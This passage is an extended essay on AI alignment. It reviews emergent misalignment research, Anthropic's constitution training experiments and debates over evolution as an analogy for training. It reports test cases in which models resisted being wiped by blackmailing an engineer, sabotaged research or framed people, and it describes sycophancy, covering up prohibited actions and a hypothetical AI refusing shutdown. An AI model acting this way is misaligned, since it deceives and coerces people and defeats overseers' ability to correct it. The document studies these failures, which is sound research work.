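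Alexander offered another explanation, in which children need no inherited morality because they start out bad at stealing. A five-year-old who thinks nobody is watching is usually wrong, so "never steal" works better for him than "steal when nobody is watching", and he may never go back and test the second rule. Yudkowsky thought psychology had ruled this out. People find a logic puzzle much easier when it involves catching a cheat than when it involves letters and numbers, which he took as evidence of an inherited ability to detect cheats. But psychologists have proposed other explanations of that result, and it concerns noticing when other people cheat, not refraining from cheating oneself.

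Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the genome. He assumed that 90% of it does nothing and that a tenth of the remainder specifies how to wire the brain:

$$750 \text{ MB} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 7.5 \text{ MB}$$

The genome has so little space that evolution had to reuse what was already there. The brain predicts other people partly by imagining being them. A small change can make a person feel some of what they imagine, so that they wince when someone else drops a rock on their own foot. This reaction helps the person win favours and allies. Gradient descent adjusts far more numbers and isn't under the same pressure to reuse a few parts, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to produce empathy this way.

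Alexander asked why engineers could not copy the relevant structure of the brain and give it a child's experiences. By the end of the exchange, he thought he had been confusing evolution with childhood. In people, these happen at different times and by different processes, but in an AI, one process does the work of both. This is also a problem for Aydin and colleagues, who want to instil values from the first token, because the weights are random at that point and there is nothing yet for a good upbringing to influence.

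### What a model absorbs from human text

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write, line by line, the code that would make a neglected AI resent them. A reader replied that programs often do things that nobody wrote into them. That point turned out to be important for language models, because nobody writes their responses, and pretraining exposes them to many examples of people who return kindness, resent neglect and test limits.

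Anthropic's *Persona selection model* reports that AI assistants seem to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to work at it. For example, Claude once told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie, a claim nobody would have trained it to make on purpose. It also expresses distress when people badger it to behave unethically.

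A pretrained model therefore already has a lot of machinery when its later training begins, and much of it responds to kindness and pressure as people do. This removes one premise of Yudkowsky's argument, but his general point that a lesson's effect depends on what is already inside the learner still holds. What is inside the model came from human writing, which includes fraudsters, bullies and decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers. Pretraining also reverses his ranking of which task is harder. Models learn to return kindness without anyone programming it, while developers struggle to produce kindness that holds in every situation.

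### Narrow lessons that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues showed that a bad lesson in one area can affect an AI's behavior in others. In *Emergent misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, while the original model gave no such answers. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment.

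One control experiment kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become hostile. Since the code was the same in both cases, the damage came from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. The model's learning resembled a child's in this respect, because people also judge an act by the intention behind it.

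A model trained to give bad answers in one narrow area can start to behave badly in others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, traced much of this effect to a pattern of internal activity associated with disreputable characters in the training text. Training on a few hundred good answers restored the model's earlier behaviour. The bad training seems to have strengthened a character that the model had already learned, and the good training seems to have suppressed it.

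Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why narrow training does such uneven damage, with some questions drawing far worse answers than others. They gave the test questions to models that had not yet had the narrow training and recorded the models' internal activity. From these recordings, they could partly predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be after the training. The harm therefore depends partly on what the model was like beforehand, as Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson implies. They also found that the narrow training shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions, with a good deal in common between the two shifts. Changing the learning schedule did not make the model behave clearly better elsewhere without also making it learn the narrow task less well.

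The same holds for good lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and the training that teaches a model how to behave. In this stage, the model reads documents about its "model spec", a statement of how it should act. Two models that read about different specs and then had identical behavioural training ended up with different values. The added stage also substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model carried out tasks on its own as an agent. This is the best support so far for Aydin and colleagues' view that early reading matters, although here the reading began after pretraining rather than at its first token.

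### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic bases much of Claude's training on a document of this kind, Claude's constitution, which employees earlier called the "soul" doc. It published a new version in January 2026. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) describes the constitution as a 20,000-word statement of Claude's values and character that Anthropic uses in both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Amanda Askell leads the company's work on Claude's character. According to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), the company is betting that a system trained to reason about values will be safer than one trained only to stay within guardrails.

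The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the constitution "both expresses and shapes who Claude is", and stresses that it gives reasons for the values it sets out. In the constitution, Anthropic says that it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, partly because even narrow training can change a model's broader understanding of what it is. Anthropic's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. If Claude had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Emergent misalignment is a more extreme example of narrow training changing a model broadly.

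Anthropic says that people develop their characters through their nature, surroundings and experiences, and that Claude's character similarly emerged through its nature and training. The company hopes Claude will come to regard the values in the constitution it wrote for Claude as its own. But it admits that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right, since Claude was trained on it.

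Like Gopnik's, the plan is to offer reasons and hope for agreement, but it allows much less room for rebellion. Anthropic wants Claude to say when it disagrees but gives very high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development. Parents make a similar demand of small children and gradually drop it. Anthropic says it intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows, but to do that it must be able to tell whether the training has worked.

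### Teaching the reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested several ways of doing this training at Anthropic. They started from bad behavior that Claude 4 had shown in three tests. In one fictional test, the model learned from a company's email that an engineer was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair, and it sometimes tried to blackmail him. The other tests gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in these ways in 22% of runs, averaged over the three tests.

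Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the test, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. They then had the model write new answers with instructions to think carefully about honesty, rules and human decision-making, and trained it on those answers without the instructions. The assistant still resisted the temptation in these answers, but it also discussed why. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

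A different set of examples worked as well with far less text. In these, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma. The user asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
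| Resisting them and discussing the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice also carried over better to other situations. The resulting model had the best overall score on a separate automated audit for misbehaviour, ahead of the models trained on the temptations. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model had just learned to recognise the test.

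Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone. Their results fit this conclusion but don't show that the reasons given in the advice caused the improvement. Claude drafted each piece of advice, then rewrote it with access to the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers trained on the unrevised drafts instead, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training, even though those drafts also gave advice about ethical dilemmas. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both.

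Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expects of AIs in general. They suspected that Claude took the blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AIs in such stories. To test this, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary conversations. With a large and carefully made set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult everyday conversations in which the AI set boundaries, stayed calm or dealt with self-criticism, and told the reader what was going on in its mind. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories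 about kind AIs would have worked as well.

The improvement also lasted when Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The three versions that had been trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage over the fourth. This does not show that they would have kept it under rewards that favoured bad behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

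### How far good character carries over

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging account on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team was by then investigating cases in which Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

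The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the temptations improved behaviour in the tests but not in the wider audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Their better methods improved behaviour in a wider range of situations, but they measured this with fictional tests and automated audits, and Lindsey wrote after seven more months of experience with models at work.

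A model's training history shapes its character, but not in the same way that childhood shapes a person's. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the sabotage tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, whereas a child doesn't become less honest when someone calls her by the wrong name. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers about values depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, so the character that Anthropic describes is not quite the same as the one that answers.

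Some training methods that work would also make no sense as parenting. Models learned facts about Claude's character better from documents than from conversations in which the assistant stated the same facts. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model may treat documents as a source of knowledge, while the conversations could also teach it that the assistant makes things up. In another experiment, they added descriptions of software tools to conversations about harmful requests. None of the conversations needed the tools, but the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. Its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so it may have learned to behave well only when it had no tools.

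Children's good behaviour depends on the situation too. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, and found that honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another. But parents have some idea of which situations will tempt a child, because they were children themselves. Developers have no similar experience to help them predict what a model will treat as a new situation, and a tool it hasn't used before or a different name can be enough.

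This makes Stinson's proposal to trust a well-raised AI hard to act on. An AI's good behaviour in situations that resemble its training reveals little about how it will behave in others, so developers need tests that they have kept out of training. Anthropic used the blackmail scenario as such a test for Claude Opus 4.5, and the model never blackmailed anyone. But Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose on its own to do something catastrophic.

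## Natural selection as a model of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have a more general reason to doubt that an AI's good behaviour will carry over to new situations. They point to human evolution, the only known natural case of a blind search producing general intelligence. People who reason from it usually make two arguments. The first is that natural selection favoured the spread of genes but people want other things, so an AI may not want to do what its developers trained it to do. The second is that human abilities improved greatly in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and an AI's abilities may improve just as suddenly during training. Either argument could be right without the other, and critics have answered them in different ways.

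### "You Don't Get What You Train For"

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies devotes its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", to the argument about goals. Evan Hubinger and four colleagues had set it out in more technical terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They gave the name "inner alignment" to the problem of making a trained system's own goal match the goal of its training. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

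1. Natural selection favoured only one thing in our ancestors, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The people who resulted do not pursue fitness. They want good food, sex, friendship and children, and they use contraception to have sex without reproducing.
3. Gradient descent works like natural selection in the way that matters. It keeps whatever improves a score, along with any goals that this happens to build into the model.
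4. Therefore an AI may end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for, and the difference may show only once it has options that it lacked in training.

Some people replace "may" in the conclusion with "will", which makes it a much stronger claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the third premise in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on their book's website, by explaining how the mismatch arose. A squirrel could store nuts because it wanted descendants and knew that winter was coming. That would take a brain that understood winter, eating and mating, but the squirrel's ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had such a brain. An urge to bury nuts was much simpler, and squirrels with the urge survived more winters. The urge is a proxy, something that goes along with fitness in the usual conditions but may not in others. Beavers have a similar proxy,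 which is to plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

People's taste for sweet and fatty food is also a proxy. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that this taste led our ancestors to eat healthily until technology produced foods like Oreos and Doritos.

Yudkowsky and Soares see the same pattern in chatbots that flatter their users, sometimes to the point of encouraging psychosis. Training rewarded answers that people liked, and people usually like answers that help them. The data did not distinguish "do what helps" from "do what makes the user say it helped", so gradient descent could have produced either.

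This account names a cause, as Mary Hesse's standard for analogies requires, but part of that cause is missing in AI. Animals had drives before they had understanding, whereas a chatbot already has some grasp of honesty, help and flattery from pretraining when the rewards start. Natural selection could not tie a squirrel's urges to the idea of winter, because squirrels had no such idea, but developers can at least try to tie a model's behaviour to the idea of honesty. The flattery is evidence that they don't always succeed, since the model also knew how to please people and the same rewards encouraged that.

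### Do people want what selection favoured?

Most people want children, and some critics conclude that natural selection did rather well at making people pursue genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *A lot of people want kids* that people would behave very differently if fitness were their goal. Men who wanted as many descendants as possible would pay sperm banks to accept their donations, but sperm banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

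They also imagine that doctors could replace all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery that prevents every disease. They expect parents would eventually be delighted to have this done for their children, and conclude that people care about children and families but not about genes.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a January 2026 post listing many objections, replies that DNA is the wrong thing to count. Selection favours the spread of heritable traits, whatever carries them. If it favoured copies of a molecule, animals would fill their cells with spare genomes, which would take almost no resources. Human red blood cells instead get rid of their nuclei. Parents whose children inherited their traits through some other molecule would still have passed on what selection acts on. This is right, and it undermines the thought experiment, but it doesn't answer the sperm bank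 example, because a donor's children inherit his traits in the ordinary way.

The post also argues that people's other drives led to industry and so to a population explosion, which a species more devoted to reproducing might never have achieved. But fitness is relative. When every family line grows at the same rate, none gains on the others, so the size of the human population is weak evidence of how well people pursue fitness. One commenter noted that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than the possible maximum, and thought that whether to call this "aligned" was a matter of interpretation. The commenter would probably call an AI with a similar relation to its training signal misaligned, but thought the analogy was a bad way to settle the question.

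The answer also depends on how one describes what selection favoured. *The Standard Analogy* is a dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist notes that one could describe a farmer's cows as bred for fitness, since the fit ones are by definition those that reproduce, but people say the farmer breeds them for milk. Described the way people describe the cows, selection bred people to find mates, gather food, win allies and avoid disease, all of which people do want. The optimist thinks aliens watching early humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex and sugar, not gene frequencies.

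Perhaps they could, but the new description helps a developer only if it is available in advance. A developer who tried to produce fitness maximisers and got people would still not have what they wanted, even if they later learned that "finding mates and winning allies" described the project more accurately.

### What a genome can specify

Critics have a stronger objection to the third premise, which is that gradient descent changes the trained network itself, whereas natural selection changes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for decades.

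To make every adult want inclusive genetic fitness, a genome would have to connect the brain's motivation to that concept. It can connect motivation to sweetness, because everyone has sweetness detectors on the tongue and their nerves follow much the same route in every body. But people have to learn the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, and nobody had it before the 1960s. Different brains may also store the concept in different ways, which would leave the genome no fixed place to make the connection. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that making such a connection for any highly abstract goal is plainly impossible if it has to work in every environment.

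Brains that want to maximise fitness could presumably exist, but natural selection had no way to specify one through a genome. Its failure to produce one is therefore weak evidence about people who can adjust the "brain" directly. The post compares natural selection to developers trying to give a model good goals only by choosing its architecture and the settings of its learning rule, and notes that nobody is trying to do this.

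Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that ancient and modern people are like two models that went through the same training procedure on different data. Modern adults grew up in the modern world and acquired their tastes there, not on the savannah. People often describe modern humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into a world with contraception and ice cream, but this comparison doesn't show a mind that has finished training changing its behaviour when conditions change. It may still hold a lesson for developers, who also reuse a training procedure on new data, though they can test each new model before releasing it.

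The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* adds that natural selection gave very little feedback. It depended on whether an animal left descendants, with no signal for which of its actions had helped. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token. This difference is real, but as the pessimist points out, it is smaller in later training. The feedback from a million-token episode with a single reward at the end is more like what an animal got over its life than what a model gets in pretraining.

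Yudkowsky and Soares accept that genomes and networks differ in capacity but draw the opposite lesson. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that natural selection could add only a handful of bits to the hominid genome in each generation. If a handful means five, a thousand generations could add 5,000 bits. Pretraining text offers up to about 3 bits per token, so roughly 1,700 tokens, or about three pages, could supply as much.

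They think this shortage explains honesty and friendship, much as Yudkowsky had earlier argued that it explains empathy. Our ancestors needed to look trustworthy before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe, and genes that made them care about honesty took up less room than complete instructions for lying would have. A large network has room for those instructions, and a model can also learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming loyal, just as it can predict drunken talk without being drunk.

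The genome's size can explain both why natural selection never made people want fitness and why it made many of them honest. If both explanations are right, developers should not expect good values to appear on their own, but they have much better tools for instilling them than natural selection had. The explanation of honesty is more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved.

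### Evidence from models themselves

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* mainly objects to using an analogy when better evidence is available. For example, the fact that most wars have fewer than a million casualties is a reasonable basis for guessing about the next war, but not for estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war, because there is information about that war in particular. The post allows that a comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, but researchers have since trained models in many ways and watched how they behave outside their training.

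The post cites no studies, but the experiments on Claude and GPT-4o in the previous section are the kind of evidence it refers to. They support each side only in part. Emergent misalignment is a good example of getting something other than what one trained for, but researchers could partly predict the damage and undo it. For present models, this counts against the claim that developers have no useful control over what they get.

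Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with much more powerful systems, and the war example slightly supports their concern. Early reports from a war are better evidence than a historical average, but they can mislead badly if the war later spreads.

Some commenters wanted to drop evolution and keep the point. One wrote that the real argument never mentions it: a low training loss doesn't reveal how the system achieves it, and without further study nobody can be confident what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions. The reasoning is short. Suppose two rules, *f* and *g*, give the same output for every input *x* in the training data *D*. Their losses on that data are then equal:

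$$f(x) = g(x)\ \text{ for all } x \in D \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_D(f) = L_D(g)$$

Both therefore get the same training score, however differently they behave on inputs outside *D*. For example, "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing" require the same behaviour from a child whose every theft is discovered, but they differ when a theft would go unnoticed.

None of the objections refutes the weak form of the argument, which is that success in training does not by itself determine behaviour in new conditions, and that human evolution is one illustration of this. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this weak form, which it attributes to Hubinger and his colleagues, but denies that evolution can support anything stronger.

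The weak form doesn't imply that behaviour in new conditions will be bad. Even the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* agrees that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clocks) correctly on every number up to a googol would probably work on larger numbers too. A system's behaviour outside its training depends on the training data, the new conditions and the method that produced the system. Another commenter on the January 2026 post suggested comparing AI training with the way a person's reward circuitry shapes the values they learn, since both processes adjust a network as it learns. The commenter thought experiments on language models were even more relevant.

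### The sharp left turn

The argument about abilities comes from a 2022 post by Nate Soares. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that at some point AI systems will start to work very well far outside the conditions of their training, and calls this a "sharp left turn". His reasoning from evolution goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains for the life they led. It never selected for rocket engineering.
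2. In a very short time by evolutionary standards, people with those brains came to master engineering and much else. With machines, they now far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.
3. AI training is also a search that keeps whatever works better, and it also pushes towards general intelligence.
4. Therefore an AI's abilities may at some point leap ahead in many fields at once, including fields in which nobody trained it.

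Soares does not mean an AI that rewrites its own code. People cannot redesign their brains, and they left the other animals behind anyway.

Soares expects that an AI's good behaviour would not keep pace with its abilities during the leap, which makes the leap more worrying. He thinks abilities generalise further than goals. Accurate beliefs and sound planning help with almost any task, which means many kinds of training develop them. Experience also corrects wrong beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions. As Yudkowsky puts it, "reality hits back". Nothing comparable corrects a goal, since a highly capable system can pursue almost any goal consistently.

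Soares illustrates this with a fictional company that trains its AI in many video games to let certain characters switch it off. The training seems to work, but then the AI becomes much more capable and comes to understand that being switched off would interfere with nearly any goal it might have. It is still good at judging what is likely in this new situation, but it is no longer willing to be switched off.

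Soares says he is summarising his view of the leap more than arguing for it. He briefly mentions the reply that human success might come from culture rather than any change in the brain. Quintin Pope developed that reply into a full argument.

### What each generation lost

Pope attributes the human leap to people passing on what they learn. In other animals, each generation learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies. It passes on only its genes, slightly altered by selection, and the next generation starts learning again from nothing. Human children also learn part of what their elders knew, so some of that knowledge remains after the elders die.

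This matters because learning within a lifetime is so much faster than selection. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, that a generation lasts 20 years, and that selection makes one update per generation. The number of brain updates in one generation is then

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, the culture still gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates for each step of selection. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

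The figure is crude because it counts steps without measuring how much each one achieves. A generation of selection compares many individuals, while much of what a brain learns, such as where a person left their keys, is of no use to anyone else. But even if one generation of selection achieved as much as a thousand brain updates, culture would still be over a hundred times faster.

Pope attributes the rapid growth in human abilities to culture rather than to a sudden, large improvement in the brain. Learning had always been fast, but its results disappeared when people died. Once culture preserved some of them, people could benefit from an enormous amount of learning that would have been lost in any earlier generation.

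AI training has no such reserve. Developers put most of their computing power into one large run, and the weights keep what each step has taught them. They do lose something when they start the next model from random weights. But Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much compute as the last, so the loss is small. If each uses *k* times as much as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used

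$$\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k^2} + \frac{1}{k^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{k-1}$$

of what the newest one does. With *k* = 10, that is about 11%. Even if training runs stopped growing, a developer who recovered everything from ten earlier models of the same size would gain about a factor of ten, a long way from 100,000.

Pope argues that a developer could repeat evolution's experience only by putting about a billion times as much optimisation into the inner learning process as into the outer process that designs it, and then letting the inner one run without supervision. He compares this to a carmaker fitting landmines as hubcaps, because other carmakers would learn little from the explosions. Researchers have tried training methods with two nested loops, but with a far smaller imbalance. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one, and later researchers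 got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

Pope names two ways rapid progress could still happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, or they could seek out new training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap, and he thinks researchers can study both in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the post in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), and Pope replied that he also rejects using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development. His calculation doesn't support that broader claim, because it concerns only the speed of progress.

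His explanation of the human leap also has a gap. Other animals pass on some of what they learn. Young songbirds learn their songs from adults, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders. If the ability to pass on learning were enough to release the reserve, chimpanzees should have had a leap of their own. Human culture is unusual in that each generation adds a great deal to what it received.

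### Developers in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience for its bearing on AI safety, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he instead compared evolution to the developers, as Turing had done in 1950.

| In biology | Training as evolution | Byrnes's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | The engineers who write the code |
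| Genome | Weights | The code for training and running the model |
| Learning within a lifetime | No clear counterpart | Training |
| Adult's thought and behaviour | The trained model's behaviour | The trained model's behaviour |

Byrnes argued that people had always designed learning algorithms themselves, because such algorithms are simple to describe but take a great deal of computation to run. A blind search would have to run the whole algorithm for every variation it tried. He therefore expected engineers to write the learning algorithm for advanced AI too, and the AI to keep learning while it worked, as people do.

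Large language models fit the older comparison with natural selection better than Byrnes's argument suggests. Gradient descent produces most of their internal design, researchers struggle to understand the result, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Byrnes knew this about GPT-3 but doubted that such a system could become generally intelligent on its own.

In his review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he considers how much of Soares's warning still holds under the new mapping. He imagines a demigod named Ev who designed human beings 100,000 years ago to have high genetic fitness. Ev gave them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tested the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusted it and left. She returns today, about 5,000 generations later, and finds people with much the same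 brains playing video games indoors, eating ice cream, and taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them.

Ev is an intelligent designer, so Pope's objections to evolution's wasteful methods don't apply to her. She knew every detail of the drives and the learning algorithm, but the results still surprised her, mostly because of things people had invented. Neither Ev nor her test subjects had faced a choice about hormonal birth control, so her tests could not show what people would choose. Byrnes thinks developers could be surprised in the same way. An AI that develops new technologies and ideas would also face choices that no test had covered.

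Byrnes thinks Pope's explanation of the leap leaves out too much. Progress needs people to come up with ideas, pass them on, judge which ones make sense, and build on those that do. Pope discusses passing ideas on at length but says little about the rest. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will know more mathematics when they come out, although nobody gave them new data. He also thinks the human leap is still going on, so it was not a single release of stored-up learning. If Ev left again for another 100,000 years, he is confident she would be even more shocked when she returned.

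In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, and that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. He warned that the remark might already be out of date, and it now is, because AI systems have settled several famous open problems. They can evidently produce new ideas in mathematics and tell good ones from bad. It is less clear how well they build on their own results over long periods. If a model's weights stay fixed while it works, a discovery lasts only if the model writes it down or developers train a later model on it.

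Ev's story shows that understanding a learner's design is not enough to predict what the learner will want after it has transformed its surroundings. The story leaves open whether the result will be a disaster. Byrnes points out that Ev is fictional, so readers can decide whether she would be horrified or pleased.

Ev also left for 100,000 years, which developers need not do. *A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) treats this as possible common ground between Pope and Byrnes, with the danger depending on how closely people supervise a learning process. Other optimists think that goals generalise *further* than abilities. In Byrnes's fair summary of their case, people usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. For example, he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. A model that has learned such preferences could apply them to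 inventions nobody has thought of yet. A reader of his review added that Ev gave people only a few crude drives, while language models learn from court judgments, books of philosophy and millions of personal stories.

Byrnes remains mostly pessimistic. He expects companies to let AIs work with less and less human involvement, and he doubts that the training that makes a model obedient today will still work after the model has repeatedly changed how it understands the world. He argues that we can't settle this by studying present models, because they haven't yet been through such changes.

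### What evidence would tell the claims apart

The stronger claims do lead to different expectations, even if some of them are hard to test early.

| Claim | Expected result if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained AIs will want the wrong things (Yudkowsky and Soares) | More capable models, with more options, depart further from what developers intended | Departures shrink as models improve, including in situations kept out of training |
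| Abilities will leap in many fields at once (Soares) | A sudden, broad gain without a matching increase in data or compute | Models pass human level field by field, in step with data and compute |
| New abilities need new training data (Pope) | Gains mostly in fields that the new data cover | Large gains in fields with no new data |
| A leap will follow once AIs can judge and build on their own ideas (Byrnes) | Knowledge keeps growing for as long as the system runs | Growth stops unless people supply data or corrections |

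Soares concedes that his view is awkward to test. He expects models to do increasingly well on tests of good behaviour before the leap, so good scores don't reassure him, and he admits that sceptics may stay unconvinced until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a leap, could change his mind, but he doesn't say which thresholds. Because his view allows for almost any result before the leap, those results give it little support.

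The claims about abilities are easier to check. Researchers could give a system a fixed library and set of tools, let it work on a subject for a week or several months, and then measure what it knows. If its knowledge levels off early, its progress depends on people supplying something new, as Pope would expect. If it keeps improving in subjects such as economics or law, where no program can check the answers, Byrnes's concern becomes urgent whether or not evolution is a good comparison.

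To test the claim about goals, researchers could train a series of increasingly capable models by the same method, then put each in a situation where it can win approval without helping anyone. The training would have to exclude all such situations, and the models would have to be unable to recognise the test. If the more capable models sought approval this way more often, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view far more strongly than evidence from squirrels does. If they did so less often, and more detailed training reduced the rate further, the critics would have the better case, at least up to the level of ability tested.

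## Breeding, domestication and competition among AI systems

The arguments about squirrels and contraception compare evolution with the training of a single model. Evolution may also act on AI systems directly. Companies release many models, customers choose among them, and developers build on the ones that succeed and abandon the rest. If this process meets the conditions for natural selection, it is literally natural selection. The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. As the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people.

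### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, inheritance and differential success. None requires genes or living things, and Darwin applied selection to languages. All three are necessary. Most computer viruses, for example, spread at different rates but make exact copies of themselves, so no new variants arise for selection to act on.

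AI systems seem to meet all three conditions for evolution by selection. Models differ, and every new one adds to the variation, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out. Some gain millions of users while others disappear. New models reuse code, data, methods and sometimes weights from earlier ones. A model's fitness is then roughly how many copies people run and how much of it later models reuse.

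### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because they will outcompete any altruistic ones that developers manage to build. He reasons that competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AI, so natural selection may become a dominant force in its development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

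*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs has behaved selfishly, whatever its motives. Hendrycks goes further in his own conclusion, where he expects selfish AIs to have no motivation to cooperate with people.

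He illustrates the process with a story that he calls hypothetical and far from certain. Companies give their AI agents goals, along with limits such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law", much like the child in Scott Alexander's example who might learn only to avoid getting caught. An agent with the weaker limit can do everything the stricter agent can, and more. If *A* is the set of lawful actions and *B* the set of unlawful actions that nobody would detect, then

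$$\max_{a \in A \cup B} \text{profit}(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in A} \text{profit}(a)$$

The company with fewer scruples therefore does as well as its rivals, and sometimes better. After months without visible mistakes, companies stop checking their agents' work. They give the agents vaguer tasks, then control of bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire, because companies that hold back fall behind. Eventually AIs develop the next generation of AIs. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could pass in a few minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

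In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives and among individuals who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from far more capable AIs.

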